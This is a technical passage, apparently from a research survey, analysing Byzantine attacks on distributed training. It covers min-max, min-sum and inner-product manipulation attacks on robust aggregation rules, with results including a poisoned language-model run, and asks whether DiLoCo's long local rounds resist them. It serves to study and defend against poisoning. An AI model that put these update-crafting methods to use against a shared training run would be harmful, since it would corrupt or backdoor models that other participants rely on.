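As the model approaches a minimum of its error, the average gradient shrinks towards zero, but the gradients of individual workers still differ because each worker draws different examples. The median condition compares the average gradient with these differences, so the update becomes easier to reverse as the model improves. Xie and colleagues argue that training will eventually satisfy the condition for every parameter.

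Krum's guarantee has the same problem. Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires r to be below about 0.017 when 11 of 25 workers are malicious, and with a fixed amount of noise, r will eventually exceed that limit as the gradient vanishes. They suggest larger batches, but the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger lets the gradient shrink only ten times further before the guarantee fails. When workers accumulate updates locally, the number of local steps also changes both the mean and σ, not necessarily in proportion.

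Distance limits are still useful. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, treat the rule's output as a gradient with limited error. They assume that the squared spread is at most G² + B²|g|², where g is the gradient and G is the part of the workers' disagreement that remains when g reaches zero. If κB² is below 1, the error is smaller than the gradient, and the inner product is positive, whenever |g|² is greater than κG²/(1 − κB²). For bowl-shaped losses, they show that training descends to an error floor proportional to this threshold.

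The attacker's advantage near a minimum may therefore be self-limiting. If the attacker pushes the model away from the minimum, the gradient grows and the rule's output starts to point downhill again. The damage depends on how high the floor is, and with 12 malicious workers out of 25 on CIFAR-10, it was high enough for training to fail.

### Newer tests

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) tested the attack against the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The workers synchronize at every step but send running averages of past gradients, which gives the defence a simple memory. The server applies Muon, an optimizer that rescales each weight matrix's update so that all its directions have about the same strength.

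With eight of 25 workers malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.1 percent when the workers' data differed strongly, 86.9 percent when the data differed less and 90.1 percent when the data were nearly alike. This fits the theory, since differences in data widen the spread of honest updates in which the attack hides.

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model of 38 million parameters on short stories, with seven honest workers and two malicious ones sending −5m. The attack's effect depended on the server's optimizer. With plain gradient descent, perplexity per byte rose from 5.04 to 8.04. It rose only from 2.27 to 2.32 with AdamW, and from 1.875 to 1.876 with Muon.

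One plausible reason is that two attackers out of nine shorten the combined update without reversing it. AdamW and Muon largely restore the length of the step, while plain gradient descent takes a shorter one. Like plain gradient descent, DiLoCo's outer optimizer scales its step with the length of the average update, so the attack would shorten its step.

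## The min-max and min-sum attacks

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, describe two attacks that measure the honest updates in every round and move as far from their average as those measurements allow. By contrast, A Little Is Enough sets the size of its shift from the number of workers, and in inner-product manipulation the attacker chooses it by hand or by trial. The min-max and min-sum attacks come from research on federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other data owners train a shared model without sharing their data. Researchers still use them as standard tests, for example in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026).

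### Building the malicious update

All malicious workers send the same vector, m + γp, where m is the honest average, p is a direction that the attacker picks and γ is a positive number. The attacker looks for the largest γ that respects a limit on distance. If uᵢ is the update of honest worker i, the limits are:

- Min-max: maxᵢ |m + γp − uᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|. The malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
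- Min-sum: Σᵢ |m + γp − uᵢ|² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|². The malicious update's squared distances to the honest updates may add up to no more than the largest such total for an honest update.

Suppose four honest workers again send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4, and the attacker wants to push the result down. Under min-max it can go as low as 2, because 2 is 5 away from the honest 7 and 5 is the largest distance between two honest values. Under min-sum it can go as low as 1, because the squared distances from 1 to the honest values add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 36 = 50, the same as the sum from the honest 7 to the other honest values.

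Neither limit depends on the server's aggregation rule, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reason that most robust rules remove updates that lie far from the rest.

Both attacks find γ by a search that starts with a large value, lowers it when the vector breaks the limit, raises it when the vector passes, and halves the step each time. In the algorithm as printed, the steps add up to at most half the starting value, so the search can never reach a γ below half that value. Anyone reproducing either attack needs a larger first step or a well-chosen starting value.

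The paper tries three directions:

| Direction | p | Share of the shift that opposes honest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed mean | −m/\|m\| | all of it |
| Reversed standard deviation | −σ, the standard deviation of each parameter across honest workers | almost none |
| Reversed sign | −1 where m is positive, +1 where it is negative | about 80 percent |

The last column is an idealized calculation that assumes training raises about as many parameters as it lowers, regardless of how much they vary, and that the entries of m follow a normal distribution. The vectors p have different lengths, so γ alone is a poor measure of the shift's size. The limits constrain the length of the whole shift, γ|p|.

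### How long the shift can be

The min-sum limit can be solved exactly. The honest deviations from m add up to zero, so for any point at distance D from m, the squared distances to the h honest updates add up to h(D² + s²). Both sides of the min-sum limit have this form, so the malicious update can be as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update is, but no further. In the example, 7 lies 3 above the average, so the attacker can go 3 below it.

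Min-max has no equally simple form, but an idealized case gives a good idea of its size. Assume that there are many honest workers, that their deviations from m all have length s, and that these deviations are at right angles to each other and to p. Then:

1. Two honest updates are √2 × s apart.
2. A malicious update shifted by D is √(s² + D²) away from every honest update.
3. The two distances are equal when D = s.

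So if p has length 1, γ is about s under either attack. With only h honest workers, the min-max shift is longer than s by a factor of √((h + 1)/(h − 1)). For seven honest workers this gives 1.15s, the same as the earlier limit for a lone attacker against Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe min-sum as the stricter of the two, but it is the looser one in the four-number example. Which attack is stricter depends on how the honest updates are arranged. If the workers form two equal groups whose updates point in opposite directions, min-max allows a sideways shift of 1.73s, while min-sum allows only s. For the same honest updates, a min-max shift is always less than twice as long as the longest min-sum shift, because two honest updates are never further apart than twice the largest deviation.

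When the attacks use the reversed standard deviation as their direction, they become a version of A Little Is Enough. A shift of one spread then means z = 1, no matter how few workers are malicious. For 10 malicious workers out of 50, the formula of Baruch and colleagues gives only z = 0.25, or 0.47 in its first version.

### Results against robust rules

The main tests used four classification datasets, with 20 percent of the workers malicious. For CIFAR-10, that meant 10 of 50 workers, each holding 1,000 images. Workers sent the gradient of a single batch rather than an accumulated update. The table shows results for AlexNet, one of the two image networks, when the attacker could see every honest gradient. Multi-Krum applies Krum repeatedly and averages the updates it picks. The last column shows results for attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tailored to each rule, which work only if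 the attacker knows the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (percent) | Points lost: A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

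Both attacks did more damage than A Little Is Enough under all five rules. On this dataset they used the reversed standard deviation, so much of their advantage probably comes from a z two to four times as large.

The attacks were nearly as effective when the attacker couldn't see the honest gradients and instead used clean gradients computed on the malicious workers' own data. Min-sum still reduced accuracy by 39.5 points under the median and 30.2 under Krum. But this attacker had data from ten workers, all drawn from the same distribution as everyone else's.

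The attacks did not always succeed. On MNIST, min-max lowered Krum's accuracy by only 0.1 points, while min-sum lowered it by 28.5. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that min-max searches a wider area, so its updates can end up too far from the others for Krum to select. If so, the honest gradients on MNIST were not at right angles to each other. In the idealized case, which assumes they are, the two attacks would have shifted their updates by about the same distance.

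The direction of the perturbation mattered as much as its length. In the attack tailored to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the reversed standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, the reversed sign by 16.3 and the reversed mean by 14.2. The reversed mean worked best under every rule in the comparison on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, but on MNIST with Krum it raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The attacker chooses a direction by testing candidates in a small simulated run with its own data, and the best direction there was also the best in the real run. This simulation would take a lot of compute for a model that takes weeks to train.

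*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by two of the same researchers, suggests that 20 percent is too high for some systems. It argues that an attacker who has to break into phones could control perhaps 0.01 percent of them. Even with 1 percent malicious, attacks lowered the accuracy of robust rules by less than one point in most of the paper's tests, partly because the server picks a few phones per round and often picks no malicious one. In a DiLoCo run with eight workers, however, all of them take part in every round, and one attacker is already 12.5 percent. The paper also considers small groups but dismisses the threat there because the participants are banks or hospitals bound by contract, which isn't true of a run that strangers can join.

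### Pushing straight against honest progress

With the reversed mean as the direction, the closed form connects the attack to the spread-to-signal ratio. If γ = s, the malicious update is

m − s × m/|m| = −(r − 1)m

An attacker who stays within the honest spread can therefore send a reversed update only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the attacker can send only a shortened version of the honest average, which still helps training.

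A plain average then dilutes the malicious updates. If a fraction β of the workers is malicious, the average is (1 − βr)m, so progress stops when r reaches 1/β. If 20 percent of the workers are malicious, r has to reach 5.

| r | Malicious update | Plain average, 20 percent malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8m | 0.96m |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8m |
| 3 | −2m | 0.4m |
| 5 | −4m | 0 |
| 8 | −7m | −0.6m |

A lone attacker among eight workers would need an r of 8 to reverse training, or about 6.9 with the min-max correction for small groups. If the malicious update isn't averaged with honest ones, as when Krum selects it, training reverses once r exceeds 1.

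### The test with five local epochs

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested min-max on accumulated updates while looking for strong attacks to use against their own defence, *FedReview*. They point out that in most earlier studies, workers sent single gradients or the result of one pass over their data. In the *FedReview* tests, each worker made five passes, or epochs, before sending an update. With 20 percent of the workers malicious and the server using a plain average, min-max with the reversed mean hardly reduced accuracy.

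Their settings imply about 80 local steps per round on Purchase-100, where 100 workers shared 50,000 records and used batches of 32, and about 180 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Both are fewer than the 500 in the main DiLoCo experiment but more than the 30 that Charles and colleagues used by default.

Zheng and colleagues write the malicious update as −λm, so λ equals r − 1 in the closed form. On Purchase-100, λ moved between −1 and 2 during training, and in other runs with a fixed λ, the attack did real harm only when λ exceeded 2. A λ of 2 corresponds to an r of about 3, or 2.6 after correcting for the eight or so honest workers in each round. By the table above, the average would then keep at least 40 percent of the honest progress, which fits the attack's mild effect. The lowest values are odd because a λ of −1 means a γ of zero, which min-max produces only if all honest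 updates are identical.

They then fixed λ at higher values, which an attacker can use only by exceeding the min-max limit. The second column is calculated, and the others give accuracy on Purchase-100 in percent.

| λ | Average update | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | m | 85.5 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 0.2m | 62.3 | 26.3 | 48.6 | 63.2 |
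| 4 | 0 | 18.4 | 27.5 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| 5 | −0.2m | 0.4 | 14.3 | 37.6 | 52.1 |

The plain average collapses at about the λ that the closed form predicts. Harm starts earlier, just above λ = 2, possibly because the server chose workers at random. It drew 10 of the 100 workers in each round, and almost a third of such draws include three or more malicious ones. When three of the ten are malicious, a λ of 2.33 is enough to cancel the honest workers' progress.

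This is some evidence that r stays too low for the attack when workers take many local steps. It is far from settling the matter for DiLoCo:

- Zheng and colleagues report no matching run with one gradient per round, so the test gives a rough value for r after 80 steps but not how r changed along the way.
- The Purchase-100 model had about 1.8 million parameters, and its workers used plain gradient descent with momentum. With AdamW the spread could be different.
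- They used only the reversed mean. That was the strongest direction for Purchase in the 2021 tests, so the choice is fair there. A sideways shift does not have to cancel the signal, and its damage may depend more on s than on r.
- They measured overall accuracy and did not test backdoors, which a long round could make easier by increasing s even while r falls.

A real attacker facing a plain average would send an enormous update, so the min-max limit makes sense only where a filter enforces it. With r between 2 and 3, as it is here, an attack that gets past Krum would still reverse training.

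### Conflicting results with few local steps

Other tests of min-max against a plain average gave very different results. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) had 1,200 honest workers train for one epoch per round and added 240 fake ones, about 17 percent of the total. The server drew a tenth of them each round. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong when the server used a plain average and the attacker saw all honest updates.

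| Dataset | No attack | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 15.0 | 99.0 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.2 | 95.0 | 50.9 |
| Purchase | 8.7 | 34.2 | 25.0 |

On MNIST, min-max destroyed the model, while min-sum had little effect. The idealized case cannot explain this contrast, because it makes the two shifts nearly equal. But a difference of less than a factor of two can determine whether the average moves forward or backward. If min-sum cancels 60 percent of the honest progress, a min-max shift 1.8 times as long cancels 108 percent, which moves the average backward. Longer min-max shifts are plausible here because the workers' MNIST data were skewed towards certain digits, so workers with similar data probably deviated in similar directions.

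The robust rules did much better. Min-max raised the MNIST error to 8.5 percent under the median, 6.2 under Multi-Krum and 5.7 under the trimmed mean. The pattern was the reverse for A Little Is Enough, where the plain average held up best.

Training failed almost completely under min-max with one local epoch and was barely affected with five, but the extra local steps may not explain the difference. In the same study, Xie, Fang and Gong varied the number of local epochs from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and found no particular pattern in how well existing attacks worked. Each worker had only about 42 images, so even ten epochs came to a few hundred steps at most, and probably far fewer. The similarity of the workers' data had a clearer effect. Existing attacks had more trouble with the defences when the data were alike, which the researchers attributed to less diverse honest updates. Shejwalkar and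 Houmansadr likewise found that all the attacks they compared grew stronger as the data became more uneven.

More recent figures lie between the extremes. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested both attacks against a plain average with 20 percent of workers malicious. Min-max lowered accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-10, from 86.5 percent, and by 18 points on MNIST, from 95 percent. Min-sum lowered it by 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST. In these tests, the attacker saw only the clean updates of the workers it controlled.

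Mouri and colleagues also object that min-max and min-sum need malicious workers to exchange their clean updates and agree on one vector, which is hard to sustain across thousands of phones. Their own attack needs only one malicious worker's data, which would suit a lone attacker in a DiLoCo run. The attack estimates the allowed distance from how far the shared model moved in past rounds. They assume that late in training, honest models lie about that far from each other, which in the idealized case means r is roughly 0.7. If hundreds of local steps push r well below that, the estimate will be too large and the malicious update will stand out. DiLoCo's outer momentum would add to the error, although an attacker who knows its settings could correct for that.

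## What many local steps do to the spread of honest updates

Whether hundreds of local steps lower r depends on why the honest updates differ. One cause is the noise from each worker drawing different examples at every step, which partly cancels when the worker adds up its steps. Another is heterogeneity. If a worker's data differ in kind from everyone else's, they pull its update the same way at every step, so the effect does not cancel.

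### Growth with a constant gradient

The simplest case is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each local step subtracts the gradient times a fixed learning rate η. Suppose the model moves so little during a round that the true gradients stay constant. At every step, worker i computes g + bᵢ + noise, where g is the average gradient of the honest workers and bᵢ is that worker's lasting deviation from it. Let σ be the typical length of the noise and ζ the typical length of bᵢ. Over H steps:

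- The shared gradient adds up to a signal of ηH|g|.
- The lasting deviations add up to ηHζ.
- The noise adds up to only η√H × σ, because the variances of independent draws add, not their lengths.

Noise and heterogeneity are unrelated, so their squares add:

s = η√(Hσ² + H²ζ²)

r = √(σ²/H + ζ²) / |g|

The learning rate cancels out of r. The table gives an example for a signal of 1, noise of 10 and heterogeneity of 0.5 per step, with η = 1. These figures and all the calculations below that use them are idealized.

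| H | Signal | Noise | Heterogeneity | Spread s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 28.3 | 4 | 28.6 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 54.8 | 15 | 56.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 111.8 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 223.6 | 250 | 335.4 | 0.67 |

From H = 1 to H = 500, the spread grows about 33-fold, while r falls to a fifteenth. An attacker who stays within one spread can therefore move the model about 33 times as far in a single round, which could help plant a backdoor. However, the attacker gets 500 times fewer rounds. The fall in r also makes it much harder for an attacker to cancel the honest progress.

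Heterogeneity exceeds noise once H passes σ²/ζ², which is 400 steps here. Further steps then reduce r little, because it cannot fall below ζ/|g|, or 0.5. With eight workers and one attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires r below about 0.23, which no number of local steps would achieve in this example. If all workers had the same kind of data (ζ = 0), about 1,900 steps would be enough.

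These values of r treat the signal as the true shared gradient. In a real run, m is an average over a few workers and still contains some of their noise. With seven honest workers at H = 1, this noise would increase the length of m from 1 to about 3.9, and the measured r would be about 2.4 instead of 10. At H = 500, the measured r would be about 0.64, close to the true value. Comparing measured values would therefore understate how much r falls as H increases.

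Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove a similar growth law without assuming that the gradient is constant. If the learning rate is small enough, the expected squared spread is at most η²(3Hσ² + 18H²ζ²), which has the same powers of H but larger constants. In the example, the bound on the spread at H = 500 is about 1,130, more than three times the idealized figure.

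### The effect on inner-product manipulation

The earlier thresholds for inner-product manipulation give the value of r above which the attack reverses the combined update. Together with the growth law, they give the number of local steps after which the attack can no longer reverse the update in the example.

| Workers | Malicious | Median | Krum, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | about 900 | not allowed |
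| 25 | 11 | about 230 | never |
| 8 | 3 | about 80 | not allowed |
| 8 | 2 | about 18 | about 340 |
| 8 | 1 | about 3 | about 150 |

A DiLoCo run with H = 500 would be safe from reversal in every eight-worker case, but a run with H = 30 would be safe only under the median with one or two attackers. With 11 attackers out of 25, Krum stays vulnerable however long the round is, because its threshold of 0.32 is below the floor set by heterogeneity.

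Xie and colleagues' median theorem gives a much smaller number. With 12 attackers out of 25, it guarantees a reversal when every parameter's mean is less than 0.289 standard deviations, which holds in the example only up to H = 8. But if honest values are normally distributed, the attack keeps working for about a hundred times as many steps.

All of this depends on the gradient at the start of the round, which shrinks as the model improves. While noise dominates, workers need four times as many local steps to keep r constant if the gradient halves. Once heterogeneity dominates, extra steps cannot make up for the smaller gradient.

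### When the loss is curved

A constant gradient is a poor assumption for a long round. If a worker starts at distance D from the minimum along some direction, and the loss has curvature λ in that direction, each step covers a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance. After H steps the worker has moved

D × (1 − (1 − ηλ)^H)

This can never exceed D. The workers reach the bottom of the valley together, and the shared progress stops.

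In the same example, suppose instead that each step covers 1 percent of the remaining distance. The first step still has length 1, so D is 100. Suppose also that the noise and heterogeneity lie in nearly flat directions, where nothing pulls stray workers back, so both grow as before.

| H | Signal | Spread s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 56.8 | 2.2 |
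| 100 | 63.4 | 111.8 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 335.4 | 3.4 |

Now r is lowest at about 100 steps and almost doubles by 500. A single attacker among eight workers could reverse training under Krum at every H in this table, since that requires an r of only about 0.95.

This result depends on the flat directions. If the noise lay in the same direction as the signal, the slope that stops the workers would also limit how far apart they drift, and r would level off instead of rising. Large models probably have many nearly flat directions, but how much of the spread lies in them would have to be measured.

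In *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, Agarwala (2026) derives the exact dynamics of a linear model trained on squared error, with SGD as both the inner and the outer optimizer. The equation has one term for shared progress, which levels off in each direction as above, and another for noise. The noise term is divided by the number of workers because averaging cancels part of the noise. Without that division, the term gives the variance of a single worker's result, which is the spread an attacker hides in.

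In Agarwala's model, the noise is proportional to the remaining error, so it would vanish if the trained model could fit all its data perfectly. No language model can predict every next word, so some noise remains even when the shared gradient is close to zero.

Agarwala also shows that splitting a fixed total batch among more workers adds noise to the training. The effect on the spread can be estimated from each worker's share of the batch. If eight workers split it evenly, each worker's gradient is about 2.8 times as noisy as one computed on the whole batch. Agarwala suggests dividing the inner learning rate by the square root of the number of workers and raising the outer rate to compensate. With a constant gradient this would leave r unchanged, but on a curved loss it would delay the point where shared progress stops.

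DiLoCo seems to leave the constant-gradient regime. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), raising H makes the workers' models diverge further and their average less aligned with the update that frequent synchronization would have produced.

### What AdamW changes

If AdamW's running record of gradient sizes stays roughly constant and matches across workers, signal still grows with H and noise with √H. But dividing by that record changes how much each parameter counts towards r, which can raise or lower r.

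Suppose a model has two parameters. The first has a mean gradient of 1 with noise of 10, and the second has a mean of 0.1 with noise of 0.2. Under plain SGD the first parameter dominates and r is about 10. If we divide each gradient by its root mean square, as AdamW roughly does, the more reliable second parameter gets more weight and r falls to 2.9. Now suppose the first parameter has a mean of 10 with noise of 10, and the second has no shared gradient and noise of 0.1. SGD gives an r of 1, but AdamW amplifies the second parameter's noise and r rises to 1.7.

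AdamW adds another source of disagreement, because two workers with the same average gradient but different records can take steps of different lengths. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the gap between the workers' updates grows in proportion to H, as it would with heterogeneity. Workers with similar data should have similar records, which would keep this effect small.

Near the end of training, AdamW makes the honest workers' updates agree less. As gradients shrink, plain SGD takes smaller steps, but AdamW divides the gradients by their recent size, which scales them back up. The noise in each step then stays about as large as before until the learning rate decays, while the part the workers share fades.

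Finally, AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Since all workers start the round from the same model, they shrink it in nearly the same way. This lengthens m without adding to the spread, so part of the measured signal may not be progress on the data.

The theoretical results below all assume plain gradient steps, so none of them covers these effects.

### Two opposed bounds on the lasting error

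Theorists usually measure an attack's success by how large the honest gradient may remain after arbitrarily many rounds. The square of that length is the lasting error. Two papers give upper bounds on it that depend on H in opposite ways:

| | Noise part | Heterogeneity part |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Diggavi | grows with Hσ² | grows with Hζ² |
| Allouah and colleagues (2024) | (f/n) × σ²/H | (f/n) × ζ² |

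Data and Diggavi (2020) believed that *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* was the first work to combine local steps with protection against malicious workers under SGD. Their server uses a filter from robust statistics that looks for directions in which the updates have suspiciously high variance. The method works as long as fewer than a quarter of the workers are malicious.

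The bound of Allouah and colleagues covers any rule that meets the κ condition described earlier, which limits the squared gap to κs². It follows almost directly from the growth law. A round moves the model by about ηH times the gradient, so to compare the gap with the gradient we divide κs² by (ηH)². This gives

κ(σ²/H + ζ²)

For the best rules, κ is roughly proportional to the malicious fraction f/n, as in the table. In the running example, σ²/H + ζ² falls from 100.25 at H = 1 to 0.45 at H = 500. The full theorem multiplies the expression by 165 and the heterogeneity part by another 6, so it predicts the trend better than the size of the error.

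The two results don't contradict each other, because both are upper bounds and the looser one can be true without describing what happens. Nor does the learning rate explain the difference. Data and Diggavi fix it at 1/(8HL), where L is the largest curvature of the loss, and Allouah and colleagues also require it to shrink in proportion to 1/H. The gap comes from two steps in the older proof:

1. Data and Diggavi limit the variance of a worker's summed noise to H²σ², which would be the right value if the worker repeated the same error at every step. Independent draws give Hσ². This costs a factor of H in the noise part.
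2. Their proof follows training step by step and charges the whole round's filtering error to the last step. Allouah and colleagues compare that error with the progress of the whole round. This costs another factor of H, in both parts.

Together, the two steps account for the whole difference: H² for the noise and H for the heterogeneity.

Part of the error in Data and Diggavi's bound also remains when there are no attackers, as Allouah and colleagues point out, while their own bound then reduces to the usual rate for training without attacks. The older bound is also of little use when a few workers train a large model. One of its terms contains the factor 1 + 4d/(3K), where d is the number of parameters and K the number of workers, which is about 25 million for 150 million parameters and eight workers. The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability, and the formula for that probability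 gives a negative value after two rounds with eight workers and one attacker.

A third result supports the newer bound on heterogeneity. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies workers that take H steps using all their data, so there is no sampling noise. It proves upper and lower bounds on the lasting error, and neither depends on H.

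Their lower bound relies on the same kind of ambiguity as the limit on κ, this time about a few workers whose minimum differs from the others', and more local steps don't resolve it. The unavoidable error depends on how many attackers the server prepares for. With eight workers and one real attacker, the lower bound is ζ²/6 if the server prepares for one attacker and 3ζ²/4 if it prepares for three.

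### The condition on the learning rate

The bound that improves with H requires a local learning rate of at most 1/(16LH), so taking 500 times as many local steps makes this limit 500 times smaller. Over a round, a worker covers at most about a sixteenth of the distance to the minimum, even in the most sharply curved direction. The gradient hardly changes over that distance, so this is close to the constant-gradient case.

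In the curved example, where ηλ is 0.01, the condition holds only up to H = 6, so the theorem does not apply to the range where r rises again.

Shrinking each step to length 1/H keeps the signal the same for every H, since the H steps add up to 1. Heterogeneity also stays the same, and the noise falls as 1/√H. In the first example, both s and r would fall from 10 to 0.67, so the attacker would lose on both measures. But the round would make no more progress than a single ordinary step, because the worker in effect uses 500 times the computation to get one very accurate gradient.

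If the learning rate stays fixed instead, other terms in Allouah and colleagues' theorem grow, one with H and another with H². These terms describe how the workers drift apart, and they are present even without an attack.

DiLoCo almost certainly does not meet the condition. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training with 128 rounds of 500 local steps each. If each local step had been 500 times smaller than usual, the run would have moved the model only about as far as 128 ordinary steps, or somewhat further with outer momentum. The method saves communication because workers take full-sized steps between synchronizations.

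Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, describe the 1/(LH) scaling as a limitation of existing proofs and note that the best known convergence rates sometimes need a learning rate of about 1/L. Their own theorem allows learning rates up to 1/(4L) when the outer learning rate is at most 1. At H = 500, that is 2,000 times the limit in Allouah and colleagues' theorem. Khaled and colleagues' theorem includes a drift term that grows with Hσ², and it covers only bowl-shaped losses and workers with the same data distribution and no attackers.

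So for full-sized steps, neither bound determines how the lasting error under attack changes with H. Noise averaging doesn't depend on small steps, so it should still help, but it's uncertain whether drift on a curved loss cancels that benefit within 500 steps.

### Tests with 5 to 35 local steps

Allouah and colleagues also varied the number of local steps in an experiment. They trained small image-recognition networks with 150 workers on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided unevenly among the workers. The server drew 26 workers per round for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10. For FEMNIST, 30 of the 150 workers were malicious. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives 15 malicious workers, but its list of settings gives 30.

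The server first replaced each update with the average of its nearest neighbours and then applied the trimmed mean. The researchers tested four attacks: A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, sign flipping (malicious workers reverse their updates) and mimic (they copy an honest worker to give its data extra weight). They raised the number of local steps from 5 to 35. More steps gave better accuracy against the stronger attacks.

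This agrees with their theory, but they set the local learning rate to 1/H, so the steps shrank as their number grew. A run with 35 steps per round also processed seven times as many batches as one with 5, over the same number of rounds. By the growth law, this alone would reduce the noise in each update by a factor of about 2.6. The experiment shows that extra computation between synchronizations can provide protection, but it doesn't test what happens when workers use that computation to move further, as in DiLoCo.

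A more recent test kept the step size fixed. *FUSE* is a defence that compares updates with reference directions computed on the server, and its developers tested it on handwritten digits with one, two and five local steps.

In *FUSE* (2026), accuracy without an attack rose from 93.95 to 96.06 percent as the number of local steps grew from one to five. The lowest accuracy under any of seven attacks fell from 92.35 to 91.45 percent, so the gap between the two widened from 1.6 to 4.6 points. Most attacks did almost no harm, except for sign flipping and inner-product manipulation, which both push against the honest progress.

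The workers in that test used all their data at every step, so they had no noise to average out. The growth law then predicts that r won't fall, which may be why the extra steps brought no protection. *FUSE* itself attributes the effect to honest updates drifting away from the server's reference directions, which gives some attacks more room.

Noise also explains a result with fewer steps. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), workers exchange models directly with each other instead of through a server. On CIFAR-10, they reached 75 percent accuracy much sooner with three local steps than with one, though they did three times as much computation between exchanges. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues more generally that defending against the A Little Is Enough attack requires both a robust rule and less noise from each worker, which workers can achieve by, for example,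 sending a running average of their gradients. Summing many local steps has a similar effect.

Chen and colleagues used rounds closer in length to DiLoCo's, with 49 or 98 local steps. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, four of which sent random noise, and the server used the trimmed mean. With the data spread fairly evenly and 98 steps, accuracy was 75.8 percent under attack, compared with 80.2 percent for a plain average without attackers. With very uneven data and 49 steps, the figures were 54.6 and 65.6 percent.

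Random noise is easy to filter out, so this result is only weak evidence about hidden attacks. The runs with no attackers are more useful. In those runs, the server still trimmed four values at each end, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with fairly even data but by 17.1 points with very uneven data. Even after 49 local steps, the honest workers' values differed so much that discarding some of them seriously reduced accuracy.

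Changing what the workers train on can remove that kind of disagreement, though taking more local steps can't. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) has each worker weight its examples as if every worker had the same mix of categories. This brings the honest gradients closer together, and it made robust rules considerably more effective in the paper's tests, where workers sent one gradient per round. Language-model training has no short list of categories to weight by, but an operator who controls the data can shuffle it before dividing it among the workers, which keeps ζ small. This isn't possible when participants bring their own data.

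## How far honest updates agree in DiLoCo runs

Several research teams have measured how closely honest updates agree in DiLoCo, mostly to find out why the method works. They report cosine similarity, the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average over all pairs of honest workers, written c here, estimates r.

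### Measured similarities

In the 2023 DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues compared the updates of eight workers after rounds of 250, 500 and 1,000 local steps. In one set of runs, all workers trained on the same mix of web text. In the other, each worker trained on its own cluster of similar documents.

With both kinds of data, the updates agreed more after longer rounds. The paper attributes this to gradient noise averaging out, and the growth law for noise predicts the same trend. If c were 0.1 at H = 500 and noise caused all the disagreement, c would be about 0.05 at H = 250 and 0.18 at H = 1,000.

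Updates from workers with the same data agreed much more than updates from workers with different data. As the learning rate fell towards zero at the end of training, c rose when the data were the same, but the similarities only became more variable when the data differed. Going from four to eight workers lowered c when the data differed, because narrower clusters have less in common.

The paper plots these similarities without listing averages, but it reports that, with different data, the length of the averaged update was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. Updates of equal length behave this way if they are at right angles. If c had stayed at 0.1, going from 4 to 16 workers would have shortened the averaged update by about 31 percent, whereas the square-root rule gives 50 percent. So c was probably close to zero, or fell as the number of workers grew.

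Khaled and colleagues report c for a 150-million-parameter model whose workers all had the same kind of data. When the outer optimizer used momentum, c averaged about 0.3 with two workers and 0.1 with 16 over the middle half of training.

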